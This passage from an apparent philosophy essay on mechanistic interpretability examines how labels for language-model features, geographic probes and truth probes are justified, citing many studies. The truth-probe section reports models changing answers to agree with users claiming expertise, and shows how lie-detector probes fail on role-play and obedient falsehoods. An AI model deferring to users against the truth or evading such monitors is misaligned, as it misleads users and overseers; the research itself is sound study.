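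Boggust and colleagues tested the language on features from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. On average, its descriptions predicted the features' behaviour about as well as those from two standard English-language methods, though the researchers' statistical test confirmed this for only some of the measures. The descriptions were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the English methods. When the describing model saw different samples of text for the same feature, it gave the same formal description 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for one English method and zero for the other. Fields became more common and lexemes rarer in the later layers of both models, which fits other evidence that features become more abstract deeper in a model.

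They also gave descriptions of 12 features to 24 AI experts and asked them to write phrases that would make each feature fire, and a similar phrase that wouldn't. For nine of the features, the experts did at least as well with the formal description as with the English one. One feature fired on times followed by "p.m.". A participant who read an English description thought the feature was about the evening and left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the formal description included it. Another feature fired on "expected to". The English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so a participant wrote a sentence about the phrase as an example that wouldn't make the feature fire, but it fired strongly. In both cases, the participant took the feature to respond to what the words meant, when it was responding to the words themselves.

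Descriptions in the formal language can also cover too much. The field "musician" describes a feature that fires on names like Taylor Swift, but it wrongly suggests that the feature would also fire on "guitarist". None of the language's elements refers to anything beyond text. A field is a set of words, although we need to know about the world to say which words belong to it. These descriptions predict about as well as ordinary ones, so successful prediction is no reason to prefer a label that refers to things over one that refers to words about them.

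### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that high scores do not show that a network has learned anything. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. The researchers took the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and replaced the parameters with random ones. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised versions, had a language model label 100 features from each, and scored the labels.

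In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Another version used a trained network but replaced each occurrence of a token with a new set of random numbers. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The difference between these versions suggests how a random network can do so well. Its parameters are random but fixed, so the word "papers" always starts as the same numbers and tends to produce a recognisable pattern in the later activations. The autoencoder can find a direction for that pattern, and the label "the word *papers*" will then predict when the feature fires. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more tokens in the later layers,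 and some of these broader features still had accurate labels.

One feature from a random network fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The describing model labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Training had given this network no information about people or authority, so the label is wrong, and its content about the world came entirely from the describing model.

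This does not undermine the evidence for the bridge feature, because there is no reason to expect a random network to respond alike to the Greek name, the English name and a photograph. Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may well contain meaningful features, but that average scores are not enough to establish this.

Later work has extended the criticism to the autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept the autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. The labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and the features worked just as well for making targeted changes to the model's output. They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7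 to 9 per cent of these directions, though they accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms, using GPT-2, that random networks can produce high scores. But when the researchers retrained autoencoders on the random network from new starting points, the same features did not come back. A feature that does come back in a trained network is therefore more likely to be a real part of how that network works. Its return is evidence about the vehicle, and would be the same evidence whether the vehicle was about a bridge or about talk of one.

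### The gloss on feature 31,164,353

Egan developed her division between theory proper and gloss for theories of brains, and its application to Sonnet here is not hers. The theory proper would include the function from text to predictions, the arithmetic of the layers, the direction that the autoencoder found, and what later layers do with it. The ecological component would include the facts that this direction is active on passages about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and that these passages exist because people saw or heard of the bridge and wrote about it. The number 31,164,353 corresponds to Egan's "internal structure 17", and "Golden Gate Bridge" is the gloss.

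The three-word gloss lets a reader guess that the feature will fire on a Greek encyclopedia passage about the bridge, and what Sonnet will talk about if someone increases the feature's activation. It also helps researchers find one feature among millions. The guesses succeed because the texts and pictures that activate the feature are all about the same bridge, which is one of the ecological facts.

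Egan ties the choice of content to the capacity being studied, and we can describe Sonnet's capacities in terms of either words or things. A gloss in terms of tokens is enough to explain how Sonnet predicts the word after "Golden Gate", but we need to mention the bridge to explain how it can tell a tourist which bridge is orange. A language model therefore suits Egan's account better than the visual system does, since people actually ask both kinds of question about it.

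The example fits less well with Egan's realism about vehicles. The smallest autoencoder has one "San Francisco" feature, the middle-sized one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. The researchers chose these sizes, so it's unclear which of the three divisions Sonnet uses, if it uses any of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that we shouldn't assume there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and that the best level of description depends largely on what researchers want to do. Yet they treat it as an open research question whether language models represent real-world entities or only the distribution of words. This nearly reverses Egan's position, because their view is pragmatic about the parts and closer to realist about what the parts represent.

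### Labels as claims about content

Beckmann and Queloz want the label to be more than a gloss. They argue that the bridge feature works in important respects like a human concept, because it brings many descriptions of one thing under a single representation. They consider a sceptic who replies that any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and that a correlate need not be about what it correlates with.

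Their answer is that the feature also has a causal role, as the amplified Sonnet shows, and that the model uses it in generating its output. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the feature does nothing, but it doesn't help us choose between the bridge and talk of the bridge as the feature's content, because the feature causes more talk of the bridge. The false statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't show what would count as an error for the feature either, because holding a feature at ten times its maximum is like putting an electrode in the toad's tectum, where the firing was a mistake on every candidate content.

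Beckmann and Queloz then appeal to function. Training is a form of selection because it keeps whatever improves performance. It might therefore give an internal state the function of representing something, as evolution does on Millikan's and Neander's theories. However, this selection initially rewards correct predictions of the next token. By Millikan's reasoning about the frog, a state selected because it helped predict tokens might be about tokens. Sonnet also went through fine-tuning, further training that adjusts a model's behaviour for its users. If that training rewarded correct answers about the bridge, there is a stronger case that the feature represents the bridge itself. The appeal to function therefore depends on details of the training that can't be learned from the feature's behaviour.

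### What researchers now mean by "feature"

Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network and for the thing it responds to, which confuses vehicle with content. Recent definitions still differ in how far they define a feature by its content.

| Work | What a feature is | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Boggust and colleagues | a direction that represents a concept the model has learned | a content |
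| Beckmann and Queloz | a dimension along which the model has learned to tell inputs apart for its task | a useful difference between inputs |
| Williams and colleagues | at a first pass, a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, which the model uses in a task | a content outside the model |
| Barez and colleagues | a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects its expression | a correlation and a causal effect |
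| Joshi and colleagues | a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activations or in a transformed version of them | nothing about content |

The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires a feature's activity to predict, and be causally relevant to, the "presence or expression" of a concept. This wording leaves open whether the feature is linked to a bridge that is present or to a sentence that expresses the idea of one. The survey defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that we can recognise in different contexts, and its examples include "a dog" and "words of praise".

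Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a position paper on causality, leave content out of the definition and treat it as a further claim that needs evidence. A label's success in predicting activations on new text shows an association, but doesn't establish that the feature corresponds to the concept the label names. They think experiments that change a feature's activity don't fully settle this either. Drawing on Quine, they conclude that the evidence leaves a group of interpretations that the available tests can't tell apart, and that different tests could narrow the group.

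For the bridge feature, such a test would have to separate the bridge from text about it and pictures of it. If someone repainted the bridge blue and no text or picture recorded the change, Sonnet would be the same.

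## City coordinates in a language model: geography or word statistics

Anthropic's researchers extracted features from Sonnet first and looked for labels afterwards. Researchers can also start with a label, such as latitude, and test whether they can read that quantity off a model's activations. A model trained on text learns which place names turn up in similar passages, and that pattern resembles a map, so success for thousands of places might not mean that the model contains a map.

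### Reading a latitude off a list of numbers

A linear probe is a weighted sum, like the rule for the monkeys' face cells. It estimates a quantity from a model's activations:

estimated latitude = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations that a place name produces, while the weights w and the constant c are the same for every place. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and choose the weights that minimize the squared errors for places whose latitudes they know, with a penalty on large weights to keep the formula from fitting accidents of the sample. They then test the formula on other places.

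Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted such probes to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Their measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

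A probe scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. The probes scored 0.88 with the smallest model and 0.91 with the largest on places that were not used to fit them. More flexible, nonlinear probes did only slightly better. The best linear score for places within New York City was 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could assign every place the coordinates of its country's centre. To test this, they fitted new probes, leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share averaged 7 per cent with the place's country included and 16 per cent with it left out, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.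 The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned more than which country each place is in.

### Four cities and a newspaper

An invented example shows how a map can emerge from text. A country has four cities at the corners of a rectangle. Westport and Eastport are on the north coast, 400 kilometres apart. Westford is 300 kilometres south of Westport, and Eastford is 300 kilometres south of Eastport. Someone who has never seen a map of the country counts how many newspaper articles mention both cities in each pair.

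| Pair | Articles that mention both | Halvings needed to get from 640 to that number | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westport and Westford | 80 | 3 | 300 km |
| Eastport and Eastford | 80 | 3 | 300 km |
| Westport and Eastport | 40 | 4 | 400 km |
| Westford and Eastford | 40 | 4 | 400 km |
| Westport and Eastford | 20 | 5 | 500 km |
| Eastport and Westford | 20 | 5 | 500 km |

The halvings turn each count into a distance in the text. Because 3² + 4² = 5², four points at these distances from one another form a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4. The newspaper reader has drawn an accurate map but can't tell its orientation, since a rotated or mirrored rectangle has the same distances. A linear probe fitted to the true positions of three of the cities can recover the scale and orientation and place the fourth exactly.

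Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together" on the 50 largest US cities, using samples from three newspapers. They compared cities by the contexts their names shared, so two cities could count as similar even if no paragraph mentioned both. They then arranged the cities on a plane to match these similarities. These positions correlated with the cities' true longitudes at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and with their latitudes at 0.32 to 0.44. Counting how often two names occurred within a few words of each other gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32, but required a trillion-word collection. Students from Memphis who marked the cities on blank paper did much better, with correlations of about 0.8.

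Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* also predict the coordinates of cities in Middle-earth. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, studied real places and concluded that building a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation.

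Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why such maps appear. Write Pᵢ and Pⱼ for the frequencies of two names and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that they occur close together. The team's main assumption is that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between the two places).

The assumption is that only the distance between two places affects how often their names appear together, after adjusting for how common each name is. The simplest language models use only such co-occurrences to give each word a list of numbers, called a word vector. The team proved that under this assumption the vectors vary across the map in waves, and that when closer places co-occur more, long waves typically matter most. A long wave can be low in the west and high in the east, so a weighted sum of the vector's numbers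 can give a rough longitude, and including shorter waves can make the estimate more accurate. The proofs cover evenly spaced places. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are not evenly spaced, the team calculated the waves numerically and found similar ones in word vectors and in the activations of a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues also found that such patterns can survive the removal of the most obvious evidence. The months of the year form a circle in word vectors, and they still formed one in the right order after the team removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear with different months, so the season affects much of the vocabulary. The researchers think geography works similarly. However, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional word-vector models can produce a map only if city names occur together,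 though another kind of model does not need this. How well a model does without direct co-occurrence may depend on how much other information the text contains.

### How much of the score the words account for

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to word vectors for Gurnee and Tegmark's places, without running the names through a network. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. Another test used a single vector for each place's Wikipedia article, which avoids confusing places that share a name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates using only short sequences of letters in the names.

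| Basis of the prediction | R² for places around the world |
|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (Barenholtz) | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Letter sequences in the name (Garg) | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia article vectors, where available (Barenholtz) | 0.79 |
| Activations of the smallest Llama-2 model (Gurnee and Tegmark) | 0.88 |
| Average position of places in the correct country (Barenholtz) | 0.96 to 0.97 |

The letters in place names predict location surprisingly well, perhaps partly because about a quarter of the names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg treats the score from letters as a floor and measures how far the activations exceed it. The largest model's activations score 0.91 against a floor of 0.61, which covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 per cent, of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. For New York City the floor is 0.33, so the best probe's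 score of 0.36 is no evidence of a map of the city.

The Llama-2 models carry information about places that averaged word vectors lack. Half of the smallest model's predictions fell within about 760 kilometres of the right place, compared with about 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But Barenholtz found that most of the advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within countries, the estimated latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, and replacing each estimate with the average for the place's true country made the predictions more accurate. A richer record of word associations might explain this advantage, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions that writers mention.

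### What the label "latitude" adds

Suppose a direction in the activations varies with both the latitudes of places and the co-occurrence statistics of their names in text. It then simulates both in Cummins's sense, and his 1989 account doesn't make us choose between them. Calling it "latitude" is still useful because anyone with an atlas can use that label to predict where a probe will put an unfamiliar town, while predicting from co-occurrences requires a huge collection of text.

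The label also unifies miscellaneous associations. In Barenholtz's word vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", the names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue, and the names of southern places are closer to words such as "dengue". It would be hard to explain why these words fall along two scales without mentioning longitude and latitude. Bennett gave a similar reason for attributing thoughts about food to an animal that gets food in many ways.

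Karkada and colleagues explain the pattern of co-occurrences by the positions of places. This shows how the pattern got into the text, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents geography or word statistics. Similarly, a cow explains the pattern it produces on the retina, but that doesn't settle whether a neural state represents the cow or the pattern. A model trained only on Tolkien could develop the same kind of structure, and a probe could read coordinates off it, though Middle-earth has no real territory for the structure to represent. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the worldly label is more than a gloss.

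The geographic and statistical descriptions can differ on what counts as an error. For example, Canadian newspapers write "centre", as British ones do. If this led a model to place a town in British Columbia too far east, its activations would misrepresent the town's longitude under the geographic description but correctly reflect how people write about the town under the statistical one.

Barenholtz's results also suggest a third label, the country a place is in. Countries are no closer to the model than latitudes are, so the choice between these two labels depends on which is the better description, not on distance. Country accounts for most of the score, but the activations contain more than that. When Barenholtz removed from them whatever a linear formula could predict from a place's country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude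 and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. So the smallest Llama-2 model contains some information about location within countries that neither country membership nor these simple word statistics explain.

### Whether the probe has drawn the map

Cummins wanted to exclude interpretations that perform the computation credited to the system, but he had no measure of how much computation an interpretation performs. A linear probe looks like a good substitute for that measure because it applies one short formula to every place and researchers test it on names that were not used to fit it, a test that a table of answers for known places would fail.

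But even a formula this simple can add geographic information that the model lacks. Suppose one activation is 1 for places in France and another is 1 for places in Japan, and each is 0 otherwise. A probe with weights of 46 and 36 will estimate the latitudes of French and Japanese towns quite well. The activations only indicate the country, and the information that France is further north comes from the coordinates we used to fit the probe. The smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 activations at each layer, more than enough to have one for every country. The probe passes the test on new towns because they are in countries that were included when we fitted it.

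The test gets harder when larger regions are left out. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, the probes did worse than guessing that continent's average coordinates for every held-out place. With the smallest Llama-2 model, the typical error in longitude for the Americas was about 150 degrees. The model could still have a map, since a probe fitted without the Americas may have learned the wrong scale for the western hemisphere. But the result shows that a probe may supply much of the large-scale layout itself even when it scores well on a random sample of places.

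*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network with features for street intersections in Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of new intersections almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.988. With an untrained, randomly initialised network of the same design, the R² was still 0.534.

Even if a probe passes all these tests and the map really is in the activations, the probe's simplicity doesn't settle whether the map is of places or of text. Karkada and colleagues showed that a linear formula can recover coordinates because co-occurrence depends on distance, so we should expect a simple probe to work on either interpretation. As with the thermostat, simplicity helps to rule out cheating by the interpreter, but it doesn't determine whether the content is nearer or more distant.

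### A map that the model uses

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines a realist proposal that requires more than a readable map. A structural correspondence pairs inner states with things outside the system so that their relations match. For example, if Lyon is between Paris and Marseille, the activations for Lyon might lie between those for the other two. Such matches are too common to be enough for representation, so the proposal also requires that the system exploit the match to perform a task.

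Exploitation has two conditions. Later processing must respond to the relations among the inner states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. Williams illustrates the first condition with neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Distances among a frog's neural states might match distances among asteroids, but this fails the second condition because the match has nothing to do with the frog's success. Some models of route planning in rats meet both conditions. They involve "place cells", which fire when the animal is in particular locations. In these models, the brain uses the connections between place cells to find a short route, and the route is short because the connections match the layout of the ground.

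There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track location and set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing one neuron did the most harm when the model had to predict a climate classification, and zeroing another did the most harm when it had to continue a phrase like "one of the oldest cities in" with "Europe". Williams also describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on two earlier models. Moving a city's activations away from those that fitted its true coordinates made the models worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped only slightly.

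Newer experiments make it less clear that models use anything like a single map. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that altering activations in the middle layers reliably shifted a model's answers in spatial tasks, but that the spatial information was fragmented, task-specific and only weakly involved in decisions. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models mainly stored relationships as links between pairs and combined these when needed, without placing everything in one coordinate system. Their tasks included invented names, so a model may handle cities it knows from training differently. If it handles them the same way, a latitude probe extracts a summary that the model never uses.

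The second condition leads to the main objection, which also arose for the bridge feature. For predicting tokens, matching word statistics is at least as useful as matching the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone writes about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but would still be the best prediction of what people write. If success means predicting text, a model that still treats Warsaw as the capital would be no less successful.

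Williams replies that the task doesn't determine how a model performs it. A model might predict text using facts about the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the correct capitals and then introduce errors. But it could also rely directly on which names such writers put together.

Fine-tuning again strengthens the realist's case. Williams argues that people who rate a model's answers prefer true ones because they are true, so matching the world helps explain why training kept the model's habits. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a rater who hadn't heard about it would still reward "Warsaw". The raters' approval is a nearer link in the causal chain than the Polish capital, and someone could say that the model's success consists in winning approval. Williams needs a reason to prefer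 the more distant link, as Millikan did when she chose the frog's food over the shadow on its retina.

Williams proposes deciding between the two correspondences by adjusting a model's activations to match either the real world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ, as they would if people mentioned Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues ran only half of such a test, because they varied the match with real coordinates but not the match with text. They also scored the models on whether their answers were correct. Neither model had been fine-tuned on human ratings, so by Williams's standard they should have scored whether the answers were probable.

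Suppose a scandal involves officials in Westport and Eastford, two of the four invented cities, and the number of articles that mention both rises from 20 to 80. Their distance in the text falls from 5 to 3, though they are still 500 kilometres apart. If we then adjust a model's activations to match the map, moving the two cities apart again, the model may get better at completing "The distance from Westport to Eastford is" and worse at completing "Detectives searched offices in Westport and". Both are next-token predictions, so even a model with only that task could use both the correspondence to the map and the correspondence to the text. A realist could conclude that the activations have two contents, or look for separate structures behind the two predictions. If there is only one structure, Egan would say that the label depends on which sentence we want to explain.

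## Truth probes: when the label and the text statistics come apart

Cities that are close together are usually mentioned together in newspapers, so it is hard to tell whether a model represents where the cities are or how their names occur in text. What is true and what people commonly say differ more often. Many people say that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, which is false, and hardly anyone says that Paris is not in Australia, which is true. Several groups of researchers have reported that a direction in a language model's activations separates true statements from false ones. We can use statements like these two to test whether such a direction tracks truth or how often a statement appears in text.

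### Negated statements and the first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small networks to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. After training on other subjects, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science and 72 to 77 per cent of statements about companies. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 56 per cent, and five of the six probes did worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated ones to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63 per cent.

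They also trained probes without labels, requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. These probes did little better than chance, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann add that no such requirement could single out truth, because truth combined with any other property also meets it. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1.

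Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements and three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their main datasets followed a template, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and they made negated versions of some. One of their probes uses the difference between two averages:

θ = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements).

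The score for a new statement is the dot product of θ with its activations.

An invented example shows why such a probe can misclassify negated statements. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is 2 if the two names in a statement belong together and −2 if they don't. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 2) and "Paris is in Australia" gives (−1, −2), so θ is (2, 4). The true statement "Paris is not in Australia" gives (1, −2), which scores 2 − 8 = −6, while the false "Paris is not in France" scores 6. If we train on all four statements, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), θ becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly. Marks and Tegmark suspected that something like this "close association" affected the earlier layers, and they found that training on statements and their opposites made probes generalise better. In the two larger models,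 probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly.

They also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely endings of ordinary text did worse than chance on datasets like the negated one. So the models' activations carry information, beyond the probability of the words, that separates true statements from false ones.

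Finally, they gave the 13-billion-parameter model some translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to mark, and changed its activations. Adding θ to the activations for false translations moved the model's answers 85 per cent of the way to those it gave for true ones. Subtracting θ from the activations for true translations moved them 97 per cent of the way in the other direction. A probe fitted by a standard statistical method classified translations about as well as θ did, but its direction had much weaker effects, of 33 and 52 per cent. The direction for probable text had effects of 70 and 54 per cent, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. A direction can therefore change whether a model marks statements as true even when "true" is the wrong label for that direction. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that, because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements,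 they could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### How well truth probes generalise now

Newer work suggests that the trouble with negation depends partly on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds well. For statements involving arithmetic or counting, probes could detect truth only in later layers.

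Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when the statements followed a request to pretend to be dishonest.

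A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction does exist. But in a smaller model, pushing the activations along this direction made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while pushing them along most directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of more specific ones, and that only those affect what the model does.

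von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closest to testing rival labels directly. They built sets of examples in which truth ran against something that usually accompanies it. In one, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The right answer breaks the instruction, as "(13)", and the wrong answer follows it, as "[11]". In another, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the false answer is the more probable one. A probe of Marks and Tegmark's type, trained on cities and translations in Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.98 when truth ran against probability, but only 0.07 when it ran against the instruction. It nearly always ranked the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth. Almost all the other probes from earlier work also did worse than chance on this test.

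Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 1.00 on all their tests of this kind, as expected, since they had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience and probability. Its results with role-play are better evidence. They collected answers that models gave as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, and put both true and false answers after the same role-play instructions. The new probe scored 0.98, while a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored 0.33. With another model, that second probe scored almost perfectly on the three tests but only 0.17 on the role-play, so there are probably other properties, not yet identified, that probes confuse with truth.

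Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, changed their word order and translated them. The activations separated true from false less clearly as the statements became less similar to the text that models train on. They had trained new probes on the altered statements, so a failure of the original probes to generalize can't fully explain the result.

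### Three labels for one direction

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have served their probes nearly as well as truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". We can compare three simple labels for a direction that separates most true statements from most false ones: "true", "commonly asserted" and "sounds like a correct answer". A statement sounds like a correct answer if its form and setting would lead someone to accept it without checking.

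These labels refer to things at different points along the causal chain. The label "true" concerns the state of affairs a statement describes, "commonly asserted" concerns what people say about it, and "sounds like a correct answer" concerns only the words and the request the model receives. Suppose a probe gives a high score to every statement in the table. The cells show whether the activation would be accurate or mistaken under each label. If the score were low, each verdict would be reversed.

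| Statement with a high score | "True" | "Commonly asserted" | "Sounds like a correct answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| People use only ten per cent of their brains. | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| Bolama was the capital of Portuguese Guinea before Bissau. | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| Elsa Brandt discovered hafnium. (She is invented.) | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
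| Paris is not in Australia. | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| "(13)", in reply to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets | accurate | accurate | mistaken |

Probes in the middle layers give high scores to statements like "Paris is not in Australia", which counts against the label "commonly asserted" if we take it literally. Changing the label to "follows from what people commonly assert" could fix this. The result with the brackets favours "sounds like a correct answer" for the probe trained on cities and translations, at least in conversations with a user, but counts against that label for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe.

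Fiction complicates the label "true". Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a fictional truth, and probes trained on empirical facts ranked such statements above fictional falsehoods. The event never happened, though people who discuss Tolkien often say it did. We could call the sentence true in the story, but then the label no longer concerns only what the world is like.

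The misconception row matters most for choosing between truth and common opinion, but there is less evidence about it. The TruthfulQA test has 817 questions, mostly about things people often get wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers are frequent in training data and that larger models originally tended to do worse on the test. Haller and colleagues' probes could separate true from false answers to these questions, but the probes were trained on answers of the same kind. This shows that the information is present in the model, but it doesn't show where a direction found with simple facts about cities would place a misconception. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that truth probes probably detect an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

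Another difficulty is that the model may have no information about the little-known fact. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers for assuming that a statement's actual truth value shows what a model knows, giving the example of a model that never encountered Bissau in training. An ordinary probe must still classify a statement about Bissau as true or false. A high score for the statement about Bolama might therefore be accurate only by luck.

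A model could learn a direction of this kind from text statistics, without direct access to the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the following text. But it could classify a new statement only by the associations it had memorised, so the direction would have improved its predictions just as much if those associations had been common errors. This is an objection to realists who base content on function and would say that the network acquired the direction because it tracks truth.

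### What a model believes, and what a safety claim needs

Different labels also support different predictions about the model's later behaviour. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives the right city when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers like this and let three models continue writing, to see whether they would take the answers back. The models did so about a quarter of the time at most.

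Yang and Jia trained probes to separate right from wrong answers to ordinary general-knowledge questions. On the new answers, the probes' scores predicted correctness poorly but were much better at predicting whether the model would retract. Models took back more than 70 per cent of their answers when the researchers pushed the activations towards "incorrect", and almost none when they pushed them towards "correct". Yang and Jia therefore say that the probe measures the model's momentary belief. This label describes what the state does, not what it is about. If a high score means that the model accepts an answer, a high score for a wrong answer accurately indicates a false belief.

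A successful probe isn't enough to show that a model believes a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts, because he buys shares according to his own. Following Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say that activations represent truth only if they carry information about it, the model uses them in its task, and they can misrepresent it. Probing can show that activations carry the information, and experiments like Yang and Jia's give evidence that the model uses them. It is harder to test independently whether they can misrepresent truth, because the label determines which activations count as misrepresentations.

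If the right label is "commonly asserted", the model may have information about what people say without believing any of it, as an anthropologist can learn what villagers say about a spirit without believing in it. If the label is "sounds like a correct answer", a high score gives no reason to think the model knows anything about the subject. The probe supports the claim that the model believes a statement only if the right label is "true" and there is evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. For the model to *know* the statement, the statement must also be true and the model must not have got it right by luck.

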